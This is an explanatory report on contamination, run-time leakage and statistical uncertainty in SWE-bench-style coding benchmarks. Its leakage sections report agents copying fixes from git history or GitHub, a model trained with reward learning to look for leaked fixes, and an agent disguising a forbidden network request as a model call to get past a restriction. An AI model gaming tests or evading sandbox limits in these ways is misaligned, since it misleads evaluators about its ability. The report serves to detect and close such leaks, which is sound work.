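On newer tasks from SWE-bench's projects, o3 scored 17 points lower than on the benchmark's own tasks, which was close to its result for other projects. If o3 were only unusually familiar with SWE-bench's projects, the old and new scores should have been almost equal, so Liang and colleagues take the gap as evidence that models have memorised individual tasks.

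That may be right, but there are other explanations. OpenAI's reviewers had screened Verified for clear issue texts, and a clear issue makes the file easier to guess. Some newer issues may concern files that did not exist when o3's training data was collected. The seven other projects may also be larger, which would mean more files to choose from, but the researchers do not report their sizes.

In *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization*, Chen, Lao and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a model to rank 100 candidate files for each issue. The version that saw only the issue and the file names ranked a correct file first 55.7% of the time. The version that also saw the first 50 lines of each file did so 57.0% of the time. When the researchers replaced the file names with meaningless codes, the scores fell to 0.3% and 39.7%. So a model can often pick the right file from a list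 without reading any code or remembering the task, although this model too may have seen the projects in its original training.

Prathifkumar and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet for the files that each fix changed, both with and without a list of the project's files. They compared Verified with SWE-rebench and with BeetleBox, a collection of bug reports from which they took five other projects. These are the results for Claude 3.5:

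| | All files, issue only | At least one file, issue only | All files, with list | At least one file, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65% | 73% | 76% | 84% |
| BeetleBox | 12% | 43% | 21% | 69% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17% | 35% | 43% | 87% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12% | 34% | 28% | 74% |

The researchers emphasise the first column, where Claude did several times better on Verified than on any other set. They argue that the task should be impossible with so little information. But naming every file is much easier when a fix changes only one, and they do not report how many files the fixes in each set change. In the last column, where Claude had the list and needed only one correct file, it did no better on Verified than on the January tasks.

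The gap in the second column, where Claude had no list, is harder to dismiss. Claude named a correct file in 73% of Verified tasks and in at most 43% elsewhere. It probably knew the layout of SWE-bench's projects much better, but it didn't necessarily know the fixes.

### Reciting the code

Liang and colleagues also tested whether models had memorized the code itself. They deleted the functions that a fix changes, gave the model the issue and the rest of the file, and asked it to write the functions again. They measured what share of the five-token sequences in the model's version also occur in the developers' version. For Claude 4 Opus, the share was 34.9% on Verified, 18.2% on newer tasks from the same projects and 13.9% on other popular projects.

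However, a fix often changes only a small part of a function, and the rest also appears in older versions of the project. On Verified, the Claude models' output was only a few percentage points more similar to the repaired functions than to the faulty ones, so most of the overlap is with code that both versions share.

In another test, the models saw only the lines just before each changed passage. Claude 4 Opus wrote the developers' exact new code at least once in 31.6% of Verified tasks. The researchers report no comparison with newer tasks for this test. About a third of Verified's fixes are only one or two lines long, so a model could match some of them by chance.

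### Disguising a familiar project

If models rely on memory, changing a project's appearance should lower their scores even when the bug stays the same. Chen, Yang and colleagues reworded the issues in Verified and gave files, classes and functions new names. For example, Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reordered the functions in relevant files and rewrote the code near the fix without changing what it does. These are the resolved rates on Verified:

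| Model | Original | Reworded issue only | New names only | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |

Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite lost 14.4 points, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage.

The disguised version would be harder even for a programmer who had never heard of Django, because the name `QuerySet` indicates that the class has to do with database queries, while its replacement, `LedgerSuite`, is misleading. To check whether this affects results, the researchers disguised 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. But a loss proportional to the one on Verified would have been only four or five tasks, so this is weak evidence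 that the disguise adds no difficulty of its own.

More than 80% of the agents' extra actions went into exploring the project. In one Django task, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to produce the same patch. Much of what the disguise removed was therefore the agents' knowledge of how to find their way around the project.

### Comparing tasks by date

A fix written after a model's training ended cannot have been in its training data. Evaluators can therefore keep only newer tasks, or compare a model's scores on tasks from before and after the training cutoff. A drop at the cutoff suggests contamination, but only if the tasks are equally hard. An older model can help to check this, as in an invented example:

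| | Tasks from 2024 | Tasks from 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on data up to 2023 | 40% | 30% | −10 points |
| Model trained on data up to 2025 | 60% | 45% | −15 points |

The older model had seen neither set, so its 10-point loss measures the difference in difficulty. The newer model lost 5 points more, possibly because it had seen the 2024 solutions. This comparison is still imperfect, because a stronger model may improve more on easy tasks than on hard ones.

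In SWE-rebench, Badertdinov and colleagues compare the date of each issue with the model's release date and mark any result that includes issues from before the release. Release dates are public, while a company may describe its training cutoff vaguely or add newer data late in training. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset.

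Early results gave little sign that scores dropped over time. Badertdinov and colleagues compared tasks from January 2025 with tasks from March and April, and of 13 model configurations, only GPT-4.1 did noticeably worse on the later ones (26.7%, down from 31.1%). The gap between these tasks and Verified was larger. DeepSeek-V3's March version resolved 39.7% of Verified but 21.3% of the March and April tasks. Contamination or differences in screening could explain this gap. The researchers acknowledge that their automated pipeline lets through some unclear or unsolvable tasks, which lowers scores.

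By spring 2026, the SWE-rebench (2026) leaderboard covered 57 tasks from February. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 65.3%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 64.4%. GPT-5.4 scored 62.8%, with no visible advantage from being released in March, after the tasks had appeared.

Scores from different months are also hard to compare. Kimi K2.5 rose from 37.9% on the January tasks to 58.5% on the February ones. In between, SWE-rebench removed its 80-step limit and began telling models the names of functions that some tests call. The tasks were different too, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 20.6-point rise came from each change. With only 57 tasks, a score near 65% has a standard error of about six points from the choice of tasks alone. The 0.66-point error listed for Claude Opus 4.6 covers only the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks.

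### Why scores fell on SWE-bench-Live

SWE-bench-Live also collects recent issues, and its builders planned to add new ones every month. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 1,319 tasks from 93 Python projects, all based on issues from January 2024 to April 2025. The best system, the agent OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, resolved 19.25% of them, compared with 43.20% of SWE-bench Verified under the same settings. The researchers suggest that models may be overfitted to SWE-bench.

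Prathifkumar and colleagues' own breakdown points mostly to causes other than having seen the fixes in training. The tasks date from before and after Claude 3.7's training cutoff, which they put at November 2024. If having seen the fix made a large difference, the score should have fallen for later tasks. It dipped slightly at the end of 2024, recovered in early 2025 and showed no clear trend.

Familiar projects gave the agent at most a small advantage on SWE-bench-Live. It resolved 22.96% of the 216 tasks from projects also used in SWE-bench and 18.89% of the rest, a gap that could be chance. The size of the change made a much bigger difference. The agent resolved 48% of tasks whose reference patch changed fewer than five lines in one file, but under 10% of those whose patch changed three or more files or over 100 lines. Reference patches average 102.6 lines in SWE-bench-Live and 32.8 in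 the original SWE-bench, and SWE-bench Verified contains many one-line and two-line fixes.

Verified may still be contaminated. Its fixes are older than a fix from 2024 and have appeared in more releases, copies and discussions, so models have had more opportunities to memorise them. But for the reasons above, the 24-point gap between the two benchmarks is not an estimate of contamination.

### Keeping solutions out of training data

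Andriushchenko (2026) describes a public collection of 860 SWE-rebench tasks with ready-made images, to which the builders add a new set each month. Publishing the tasks lets other researchers check the results, but it also makes the tasks available for training. A task from February is useful for testing a model released in January, but a model released the following year may have trained on it. Dated evaluation therefore needs a constant supply of new tasks, and each new set may differ in difficulty from the last.

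Other defences aim to keep a task usable for longer. They protect against different kinds of prior knowledge:

| Measure | The project | The fix | The benchmark entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary string in the dataset | Familiar | Possibly seen | Unseen if developers filter it out |
| Reworded instruction | Familiar | Possibly seen | Partly disguised |
| Held-out task from a public project | Familiar | Possibly seen | Unseen |
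| Private company code | Unfamiliar | Unseen | Unseen |

A *canary string* is unique text that a benchmark builder puts in each file. AI developers can search their training data for the string and discard every file that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, its developers evidently didn't remove all of those files. OpenAI recommends strict filtering for canary strings and password protection for published datasets. Both measures depend on everyone's cooperation, since a single copy without the string or the password can still end up in training data. They also work poorly for mined tasks, because a builder can mark the dataset but not Django's own repository, where the fix remains public.

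Rewording the instruction has the same weakness, because a model that memorised a fix in training can still reproduce it when the bug is paraphrased. In the experiment with disguised projects, rewording did not change the scores of two models and lowered the third's by only two points.

Held-out tasks keep the instruction, the tests and the choice of commit secret. *SWE-Bench Pro* holds back 858 such tasks. If models score much higher on the public tasks than on held-out ones of similar difficulty, developers have probably trained on the public set or tuned their agents to it. But if the original projects are public, models may have seen the fixes for both sets in training, and the comparison will not reveal this. Writing new tasks avoids this problem. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) had engineers write 100 change requests for existing projects, released 24 and held back 76. The solutions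 had never been part of the projects' histories, although models may still have seen the projects in training.

Private code offers the most protection. The 276 Pro tasks from start-ups were much harder for models than the public ones, but the companies' code may be harder to work with, so the difference does not measure contamination. Specific Labs, which licenses code from companies, reports in *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) that the best of eight systems resolved 38.8% of attempts. The benchmark has only ten tasks, so one unfair test could change a score by up to ten points, and outsiders cannot inspect the private tests to find it. Private tasks also do not stay fully secret when an agent works on them through a company's online service, because that company receives the instruction and the code the agent reads. The benchmark's builder has to trust the company not to train on them.

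## Solutions found during the test itself

Every mined task already has a fix, so a model that did not memorise it in training may still find it during the run. The container image may contain commits made after the version the model is given, including the fix, and a model with network access can read the merged pull request on GitHub. This *run-time leakage* is easier to deal with than training contamination, because the people who run a benchmark control its containers and their network access.

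Looking up a fix can be legitimate. An engineer repairing an old version of Django would sensibly check whether a later version already contains the repair. But new bugs have no published fix, so a score that depends on such lookups is a poor guide to how a model would handle them.

### How later commits stayed in the images

SWE-bench's original build script copied a project's whole repository from GitHub, reset the files to their state before the change, and removed the link to GitHub. The reset didn't delete any history. Epoch AI pointed out that later releases could still be available under their version tags, and that an agent could perhaps recover commits that no branch or tag pointed to. The engineer who raised this thought it was probably not a problem yet but could become one with future models.

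In 2025, a report on SWE-bench's GitHub page described agents finding fixes in the repository's later commits. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026) reports that the SWE-bench team then removed these commits from its images and made further corrections in early 2026. Old images that evaluators had already downloaded still contained the later commits.

The corrections also missed a related benchmark. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that the code used to build SWE-bench Multilingual's images removed later commits from Python projects but not from projects in other languages. Agents could use a pull request number in the instruction to find the fix. After the researchers removed the later commits, none of the eight models they tried scored higher than before. Scores fell by 8.0 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7, 5.0 for Kimi 2.6 and 2.0 for Qwen 3.6-flash. Each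 score comes from a single run on 300 tasks, so the smaller drops could be due to chance, but chance alone would probably have raised at least one of the eight scores.

SWE-Bench Pro had the same fault, which users reported in 2025 and again in 2026. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) found in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* that the fault raised the scores of affected models by up to 6.9%. In June 2026 the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index because some models had copied fixes from the commit history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

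Models can learn to look for fixes during training. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained on mined tasks whose images still contained the fix. At step 10, about 5% of its attempts used a Git command that reached past the before tree. By step 200, 99% did, because attempts that found the fix earned more reward. Evaluators can correct an inflated score by closing the leak and rerunning the test, but developers have to retrain a model that has learned to look for fixes.

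### Cursor's audit of 731 attempts

Jain works at Cursor, which sells a code editor and a coding model called Composer. For the company's study, an AI agent read the transcripts of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. The agent saw the instruction and everything the model had done, but not whether the attempt had passed. It judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. In 57% of all attempts, the model found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the repository's history.

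Some agents realised that a bug was old and then searched for an existing fix. In one Multilingual task, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in the program jq, but the copy that came with the operating system was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent concluded that someone had already fixed the bug and searched for the fix.

Cursor then repeated the tests in isolated containers, with no project history and almost no network access:

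| Model | Pro, open | Pro, isolated | Loss on Pro | Loss on Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points | 9.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points | 7.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | under 1 point | 0.3 points |

These losses were uneven enough to change rankings. Cursor lists 18 combinations of model and reasoning effort on Multilingual. Isolation moved Composer 2.5 from ninth place to last and the older Opus 4.6, at its highest effort, from fifteenth to eighth.

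Retrieved fixes account for 63% of Opus 4.8's original successes, or about 55 of its 87.1 points, but isolation lowered its score by only 14 points. Apparently, the model could solve about three quarters of those tasks without help and looked up the fix because that was easier.

Cursor has an interest in these results because it prefers its own benchmark, CursorBench, which uses private code that outsiders cannot inspect. But its own model's score fell more on Pro than any other model's in the study, and the before-and-after scores do not depend on the auditor's judgement. The 63% figure does depend on it, and Jain does not report how often people agreed with the auditor. Jain also notes that the size of the losses depends on the prompt. Agents looked for fixes more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

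Keeping code private does not by itself prevent this kind of leakage. Superconductor, which sells a workspace for coding agents, built a benchmark from ten pull requests to its own product. Rajendhran, in *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, reports that 49 of 339 attempts retrieved the original solution and 32 of those reused its code directly. Twelve of the 49 searched GitHub, and others found the solution in the local history or downloaded the branch that contained it. Jain found generally smaller losses for GPT models, but 16 of these 49 attempts came from versions of GPT-5.6. After Superconductor closed the leaks and repeated the affected attempts, Grok 4.5 in Cursor's software fell from first to eighth.

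### Two more counts on SWE-Bench Pro

While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied the reference patch from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of these tasks, or about two thirds, compared with about three quarters in the estimate above. The other 114 are 15.6% of the benchmark's 731 tasks, close to Opus 4.8's loss in Cursor's study.

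Some of the 114 are probably due to bad luck, since a model can solve a task on the first try and fail it on the second. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* is another repair of the same benchmark. Dan and colleagues report that when its builders blocked the leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. Chance alone would produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other, so the 15 suggest that chance explains only a small part of the 186.

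Agents vary greatly in how often they look for the fix. In a later test by Dan and colleagues with the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted a code-hosting site in only 32 of 642 attempts, and in 25 of these it downloaded the task's own repository. A correction based on one model's behaviour would therefore be wrong for another, so evaluators have to close the leak and rerun each model.

### Removing the fix from the repository

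An evaluator can delete only the later commits, or delete the whole history and start again with one commit:

```
original repository:    A — B — C — D — E     (C: before tree, D: fix)
after pruning:          A — B — C
after reinitialising:   C
```

Git keeps a commit for as long as anything refers to it, so pruning has to remove the references before it can delete the commits. Liu and colleagues do this in five steps when they prepare a container:

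1. They detach the checked-out files from their branch, so that deleting the branch does not also remove the before tree.
2. They delete every branch and tag.
3. They remove every *remote*, a stored address from which Git can download more commits.
4. They clear the *reflog*, Git's record of where its branches pointed earlier.
5. They run Git's garbage collection, which deletes everything that nothing refers to any more.

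Liu and colleagues let a container start even if one of these steps fails, so that a slow garbage collection cannot ruin an attempt. Because such a failure would go unnoticed, they also check that no branches, tags or remotes remain. They found from this check that an earlier training run had gone 240 steps without any pruning.

Their check would miss a failure of the last step. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026), a study of a code index for agents, warns that deleting the references leaves the commits in storage, where anyone who knows a commit's identifier can still read it. A benchmark builder usually knows the identifier of the fix, so a better test is to look up that commit with Git in the finished container and require an error. Copies of the fix on other branches have different identifiers, so the builder should also check that Git stores only the before tree and its ancestors.

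Reinitialising the repository is simpler and less error-prone. Cursor deletes the history, saves the code from before the change as the only commit of a new repository, and restores the original history for grading in case the tests need it.

It also removes older commits that happen to contain the answer, which pruning cannot do. *Code Isn't Memory* checked 386 transcripts after pruning and found five in which the agent had opened an old commit that changed one of the same files as the fix. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar case from bluemonday, a Go library that removes dangerous code from web pages. The bug was a regression, meaning that something had stopped working. With the full history available, an agent searched for an issue number, found a commit containing the change it needed and copied it almost line by line. The agent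 called this "the fix pattern used before", which suggests that the commit was older than the bug.

If so, the agent did what a good maintainer would do, using history that would have been available on the day somebody reported the bug. Such commits make the task easier, and whether an evaluator should remove them depends on what the benchmark is for.

Pruning uses more storage because each task needs a history that ends at a different commit. LogicStar had to split the histories into pieces for this reason. Epoch AI instead removes later history only when it starts a container, so the stored images can share one copy.

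### Restricting the network

Blocking all network access during the test is rarely practical, because the agent usually has to reach a model on a company's servers. Dan and colleagues allow only that connection. Gemini 3.8 Flash once disguised a request to a Go package server as a message to the model, and the restriction blocked it.

Two gaps in network restrictions are easy to overlook. Some agent programs offer a web search that runs on the provider's servers, so restricting the container does not affect it. Dan and colleagues switch these tools off separately. Evaluators may also configure the agent's programs to use a *proxy*, a server that forwards only approved requests. Liu and colleagues point out that the model can see this setting and remove it, so they also block direct connections at the network level. Each container tries to reach a few forbidden addresses when it starts, and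 if any of them responds, the agent's attempt at the task ends immediately.

Other evaluators allow more:

| What the agent can reach | Used by | Where it might still find the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model | Dan and colleagues | Web tools that run outside the container |
| The model and package servers | Jain; Liu and colleagues | Later releases of the project |
| Everything except GitHub | Rajendhran | Copies on other websites |

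Package servers are a weak point because many carry the project itself. An agent that can install any version of Django can download one that includes the login fix. The proxy could hide every release newer than the before tree. The proxy itself would have to enforce this cutoff, since the agent could change a date limit in its own installer.

Blocking only GitHub is probably enough for Superconductor's own code, which has few copies elsewhere. It is much less suitable for SWE-bench, whose fixes and hidden tests are on several sites. One agent in Cursor's study found a web page that showed both.

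Enforced isolation seems to stop models from looking up solutions during the test. Liu and colleagues gave a model with 27 billion parameters 60 attempts in containers with the network and history open. It passed 65.0% of them, compared with 50.0% in closed containers. Sixty attempts are too few to measure the difference precisely, but the transcripts show that 19 of the 39 successful attempts in the open containers had used the history or the network to find the solution, while none of the attempts in the closed containers had done so.

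### What isolation costs

Without a network, an agent can use only the packages in the image, so the builder has to install everything the project, its tests and a reasonable solution might need. If something is missing, the agent may be unable to test its work, and a few agents have made fake libraries instead.

Some tests also need the internet. Liu and colleagues dropped nine SWE-bench Verified tasks because their tests contact outside websites, for example to upload a file or check that links still work. Models had solved all nine with a connection, but every offline attempt timed out. Epoch AI also runs Verified offline and leaves out 16 tasks, some of them for this reason. It calculates that this could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and probably changes it by far less. Dan and colleagues keep such tasks by cutting off network access while the agent works and restoring it for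 grading.

Telling a model not to use the web can also cut it off from legitimate information, because bug reports often link to a screenshot, a discussion or a page of documentation. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) acknowledges this loss but bans web access anyway, on the grounds that leakage is the more serious risk. A benchmark builder could reduce the loss by saving the linked pages in the image, after checking that they do not reveal the fix.

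The same paper bans two common Git commands for reading history, `git log` and `git show`. Where an agent's settings cannot block them, it counts any successful attempt that used one as a failure. This seems too strict, because reading the history is harmless if the later commits are gone. All 339 attempts in Superconductor's study ran Git commands, most often `git log`, but only 49 found the solution.

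Some tasks require the repository's history. *SWE-Time* (2026) gives agents a report of something that has stopped working, and one of the tasks is to find the commit that broke it. Reinitialising the repository would make this task impossible, so *SWE-Time* keeps the real commits up to a cutoff date and removes the rest.

Agents appear to score only slightly lower on ordinary bug fixes when they work without version history or the web. Under the same restrictions as Opus 4.8 in Cursor's study, Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on both benchmarks. Its scores should have fallen further if it had relied heavily on old commits or online documentation to write its own fixes. Newer models may make better use of these sources, so part of Opus 4.8's loss could come from losing access to them. An evaluator could measure that part by testing the same model with and without the earlier history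 and a saved copy of the documentation, while blocking access to the fix in both runs.

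## What a score means once errors are counted

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next. The resolved rate from a single run is therefore only an estimate of *pass@1*, the probability that one attempt at a task passes, averaged over all tasks. Two related measures use several attempts. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts passes, and *pass^k* is the probability that all of them do. If an evaluator makes *m* attempts at each task and *c* of them pass, the estimates are

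```
pass@k  =  average over all tasks of   1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)
pass^k  =  average over all tasks of   C(c, k) / C(m, k)
```

Here C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* attempts out of *m*. A task that a model passes in 3 of 10 attempts counts as 30% in the pass@1 average, 92% in the pass@5 average and 0% in the pass^5 average.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models ten times on all of SWE-bench Verified, with two agent programs and two settings for randomness. These are the results for two of the twelve combinations (DeepSWE-preview is a model and has nothing to do with the DeepSWE benchmark):

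| Measure | Question it answers | DeepSWE-preview | Devstral-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | Will one attempt pass? | 34.4% | 63.5% |
| pass@5 | Will at least one of five pass? | 52.9% | 76.2% |
| pass^5 | Will all five pass? | 15.5% | 49.1% |

Pass@5 is useful to somebody who can recognise a correct solution among five. A benchmark's hidden tests can do this, but a programmer with a new bug has no such tests. Pass^5 matters more to somebody who wants to leave an agent unsupervised. Brand and Denain think pass@1 from a single attempt is closest to what users of coding tools experience. They also note that some agent programs write several solutions and submit the best one, which raises both the score and the cost.

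### Chance in the tasks and in the runs

A benchmark contains only some of the tasks that its builders could have mined, and another selection would have given another score. If a model passes a share *s* of *n* independent tasks, the usual estimate of this uncertainty is

```
standard error  =  √( s × (1 − s) / n )
95% interval    =  s ± 1.96 × standard error
```

| Benchmark | Tasks | Score near 50% | Score near 90% |
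|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, Hard part | 51 | ±13.7 points | ±8.2 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | ±4.4 points | ±2.6 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public part | 731 | ±3.6 points | ±2.2 points |

On the 51 Hard tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 92.2%, a difference of three tasks. The simple formula for the interval is also unreliable for scores near 100%. Opus 5 failed four of the 642 tasks in the full set, and the formula gives an interval from 98.8% to almost exactly 100%. Dan and colleagues instead use the Wilson interval, which accounts for the limit at 100% and runs from 98.4% to 99.8%.

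Running every task several times reduces the error that comes from luck during the run, but not the error that comes from the choice of tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a case where the chance of solving a task is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so luck during the run accounts for two thirds of the variance. With that spread, running each of 731 tasks four times would narrow the interval from ±3.6 to about ±2.6 points, and no number of runs could bring it below ±2.1.

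Bjarnason and colleagues found that luck separated the best and worst of the ten runs by 2.2 to 6.0 points within each of their twelve combinations. Setting the model's *temperature* to 0, so that it always picks the most probable next token, did not help, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the choice. In one Django task, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens. One then searched a single file and put its code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole folder and solved the task.

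The researchers calculate that, with a typical amount of variation, an evaluator needs nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement, and 36 runs for a one-point improvement. Many announcements of gains this small are based on one run.

### Tasks from the same project

The formula for the standard error assumes that results on different tasks are independent. But a model that does well on some Django tasks will tend to do well on others. Django tasks make up nearly half of Verified, and five projects supply over 80% of the benchmark.

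Even a weak correlation between results on tasks from the same project makes a score less certain. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, 50 from each of ten projects, and the results of any two tasks from the same project have a correlation of 0.05. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, and an interval of ±4.4 points becomes ±8.1. Miller recommends *clustered* standard errors, which account for these correlations using the data. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one. With only a dozen projects, the clustered estimate is rough, so a benchmark builder who wants precise general conclusions needs more projects as well as more tasks.

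Published error bars are often too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software produces standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small.

### Comparing two models task by task

Two models that attempt the same benchmark face the same easy and hard tasks, so much of the uncertainty in their separate scores cancels out when an evaluator compares them. Dan and colleagues ran the model Kimi K3 on 642 tasks with two agent programs, Pi and OpenCode:

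| | Passed with OpenCode | Failed with OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| **Passed with Pi** | 619 tasks with the same result (this cell and the one below right) | 6 |
| **Failed with Pi** | 17 | |

The scores were 96.0% and 97.7%, a difference of 1.7 points. If the scores are treated as separate measurements, the interval for that difference is about ±1.9 points, which includes zero. A paired comparison uses only the 23 tasks on which the two programs had different results, and it narrows the interval to about ±1.5 points, which excludes zero. Those tasks split 6 to 17, and a split that uneven would occur about 3% of the time if the programs were equally good. This is still weak evidence, because it was one of nine comparisons in the study, and one in nine can easily look significant by chance.

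A paired comparison requires each model's result on every task. The leaderboard for *sudo L7* (2026), a 60-task test of senior engineering work, publishes only one pass rate per model, so the paper can only bound the uncertainty. It treats Claude Sonnet 5.5's 4.5-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 as noise, but Claude Fable 5.2's 20-point lead over Fable 5.1 exceeds even the most cautious margin, 17.3 points.

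### How wrong grades change a score

More tasks and more runs do not remove grading errors, because an unfair test is unfair every time. Let *p* be the share of a model's solutions that are correct, *a* the rate at which wrong solutions pass, and *b* the rate at which correct ones fail. The observed score *s* then consists of the correct solutions that pass and the wrong ones that pass:

```
s  =  p × (1 − b)  +  (1 − p) × a
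```

With Datacurve's estimates for SWE-Bench Pro, *a* = 0.085 and *b* = 0.24, the formula gives

```
true rate 50%:   0.5 × 0.76  +  0.5 × 0.085  =  42%
true rate 80%:   0.8 × 0.76  +  0.2 × 0.085  =  63%
```

A real difference of 30 points between two models shrinks to about 20 in their measured scores. The two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of about 26%, so measured scores are too high for models below that rate and too low for models above it.

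Solving for *p* gives a correction:

```
p  =  (s − a) / (1 − a − b)
```

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it when a language model does the grading. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it as above. Both papers estimate the two error rates from a separate set of answers whose correctness is known.

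The correction also increases uncertainty. Here it divides by 0.675, so a sampling error of ±3.6 points becomes ±5.4, not counting any errors in *a* and *b*.

The correction turns the best score that OpenAI reported on Pro, 80.3%, into a true rate of 106%. Since that is impossible, the two error rates cannot both be right for that model. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve estimated them from 30 randomly chosen tasks and ten model configurations. Those tasks may have been unrepresentative. The formula also requires *a* to be a share of wrong solutions and *b* a share of correct ones, as VentureBeat describes them. If Datacurve had divided by all attempts instead, the calculation would be different.

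Another likely reason is that error rates differ between models. A model that remembers the original fix will use the names that an overspecified test demands, so the test rejects fewer of its correct solutions. In this invented example, model B has such an advantage and model A does not:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 70% | 65% |
| Correct solutions that fail (*b*) | 24% | 10% |
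| Wrong solutions that pass (*a*) | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Observed score | 55.8% | 61.5% |
| Score corrected with model A's error rates | 70.0% | 78.5% |

Model A is better by 5 points but scores 5.7 points lower, and the correction widens this false gap to 8.5 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this danger when evaluators apply the same error rates to several models, and finds that the danger grows as the grader gets worse. The remedy is to check a separate sample of passes and failures for each model. That takes a lot of expert time, and repairing the tests may take less work.

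### Scoring 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken

OpenAI reported that the best models' pass rate on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited the same tasks and judged about 30% of them broken. Some of the tasks judged broken must still be passable, because otherwise the pass rate could not exceed about 70%.

A model that scores 80.3% has passed 587 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI's agents judged 200 tasks broken, which leaves 531 sound ones, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. If the engineers' count of 249 broken tasks is used instead, the model must have passed at least 105 of them.

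Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests are weak. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, describes one from the forum software NodeBB. The task is to let users register with only an invitation token, without an email address, but both tests still supply one. A correct solution passes these tests, and so might a solution that ignores the main request. Weak tests therefore do not limit scores. Counting tasks whose main fault is a weak test as passable raises the supposed ceiling to about 77% by the agents' count and 75% by the engineers', still a few points short of 80.3%.

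The rest must have come from tasks whose tests or instructions were unfair, or from auditors' mistakes. A model can guess an unstated detail, especially if most programmers would make the same choice. Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks whose instructions they had repaired. Before the repair, nine of these had each been solved by at least one of their earlier agent configurations, and the other 18 had been solved by none.

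Memory or retrieval can also help a model pass an unfair test. In a task from Flipt, the developers had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of", and only code with the same mistake passes the tests. A programmer who follows the instruction therefore fails, but a model can pass by reproducing the original code. When Cursor isolated the containers, it found that retrieval can add many points to a Pro score.

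A model can therefore score above 70% without cheating, but some of its passes then provide little evidence about whether it can solve a problem from its description.

### Agent software, time and memory

A score belongs to a combination of model, agent program and machine. CAIS (the Center for AI Safety) ran three OpenAI models on SWE-Bench Pro with Terminus-2, a simple program that gives the model only a command line, and with Codex, OpenAI's own agent program:

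| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | OpenAI's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

The smallest model scored almost 15 points higher with Codex and overtook the middle one, though the differences between those two could easily be due to chance. A developer's own program does not always produce the higher score. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 56.7% with Terminus-2, higher than the 53.4% Anthropic had reported.

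Dan and colleagues tested three models with three agent programs. Changing the program changed the score by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. Across all the individual results, the choice of task explained 31.7% of the variance, the model 2.65% and the agent program 0.29%. The last two shares can be small even though the program made a large difference for Inkling, because all three models passed more than 84% of the tasks with every program, and most of the variance in single results comes from the tasks and from chance.

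The three programs also differ in hidden limits. One, mini-swe-agent, stops any command after 30 seconds, while the other two have no such limit. By comparison, the 50-minute limit per task lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's score by at most two points.

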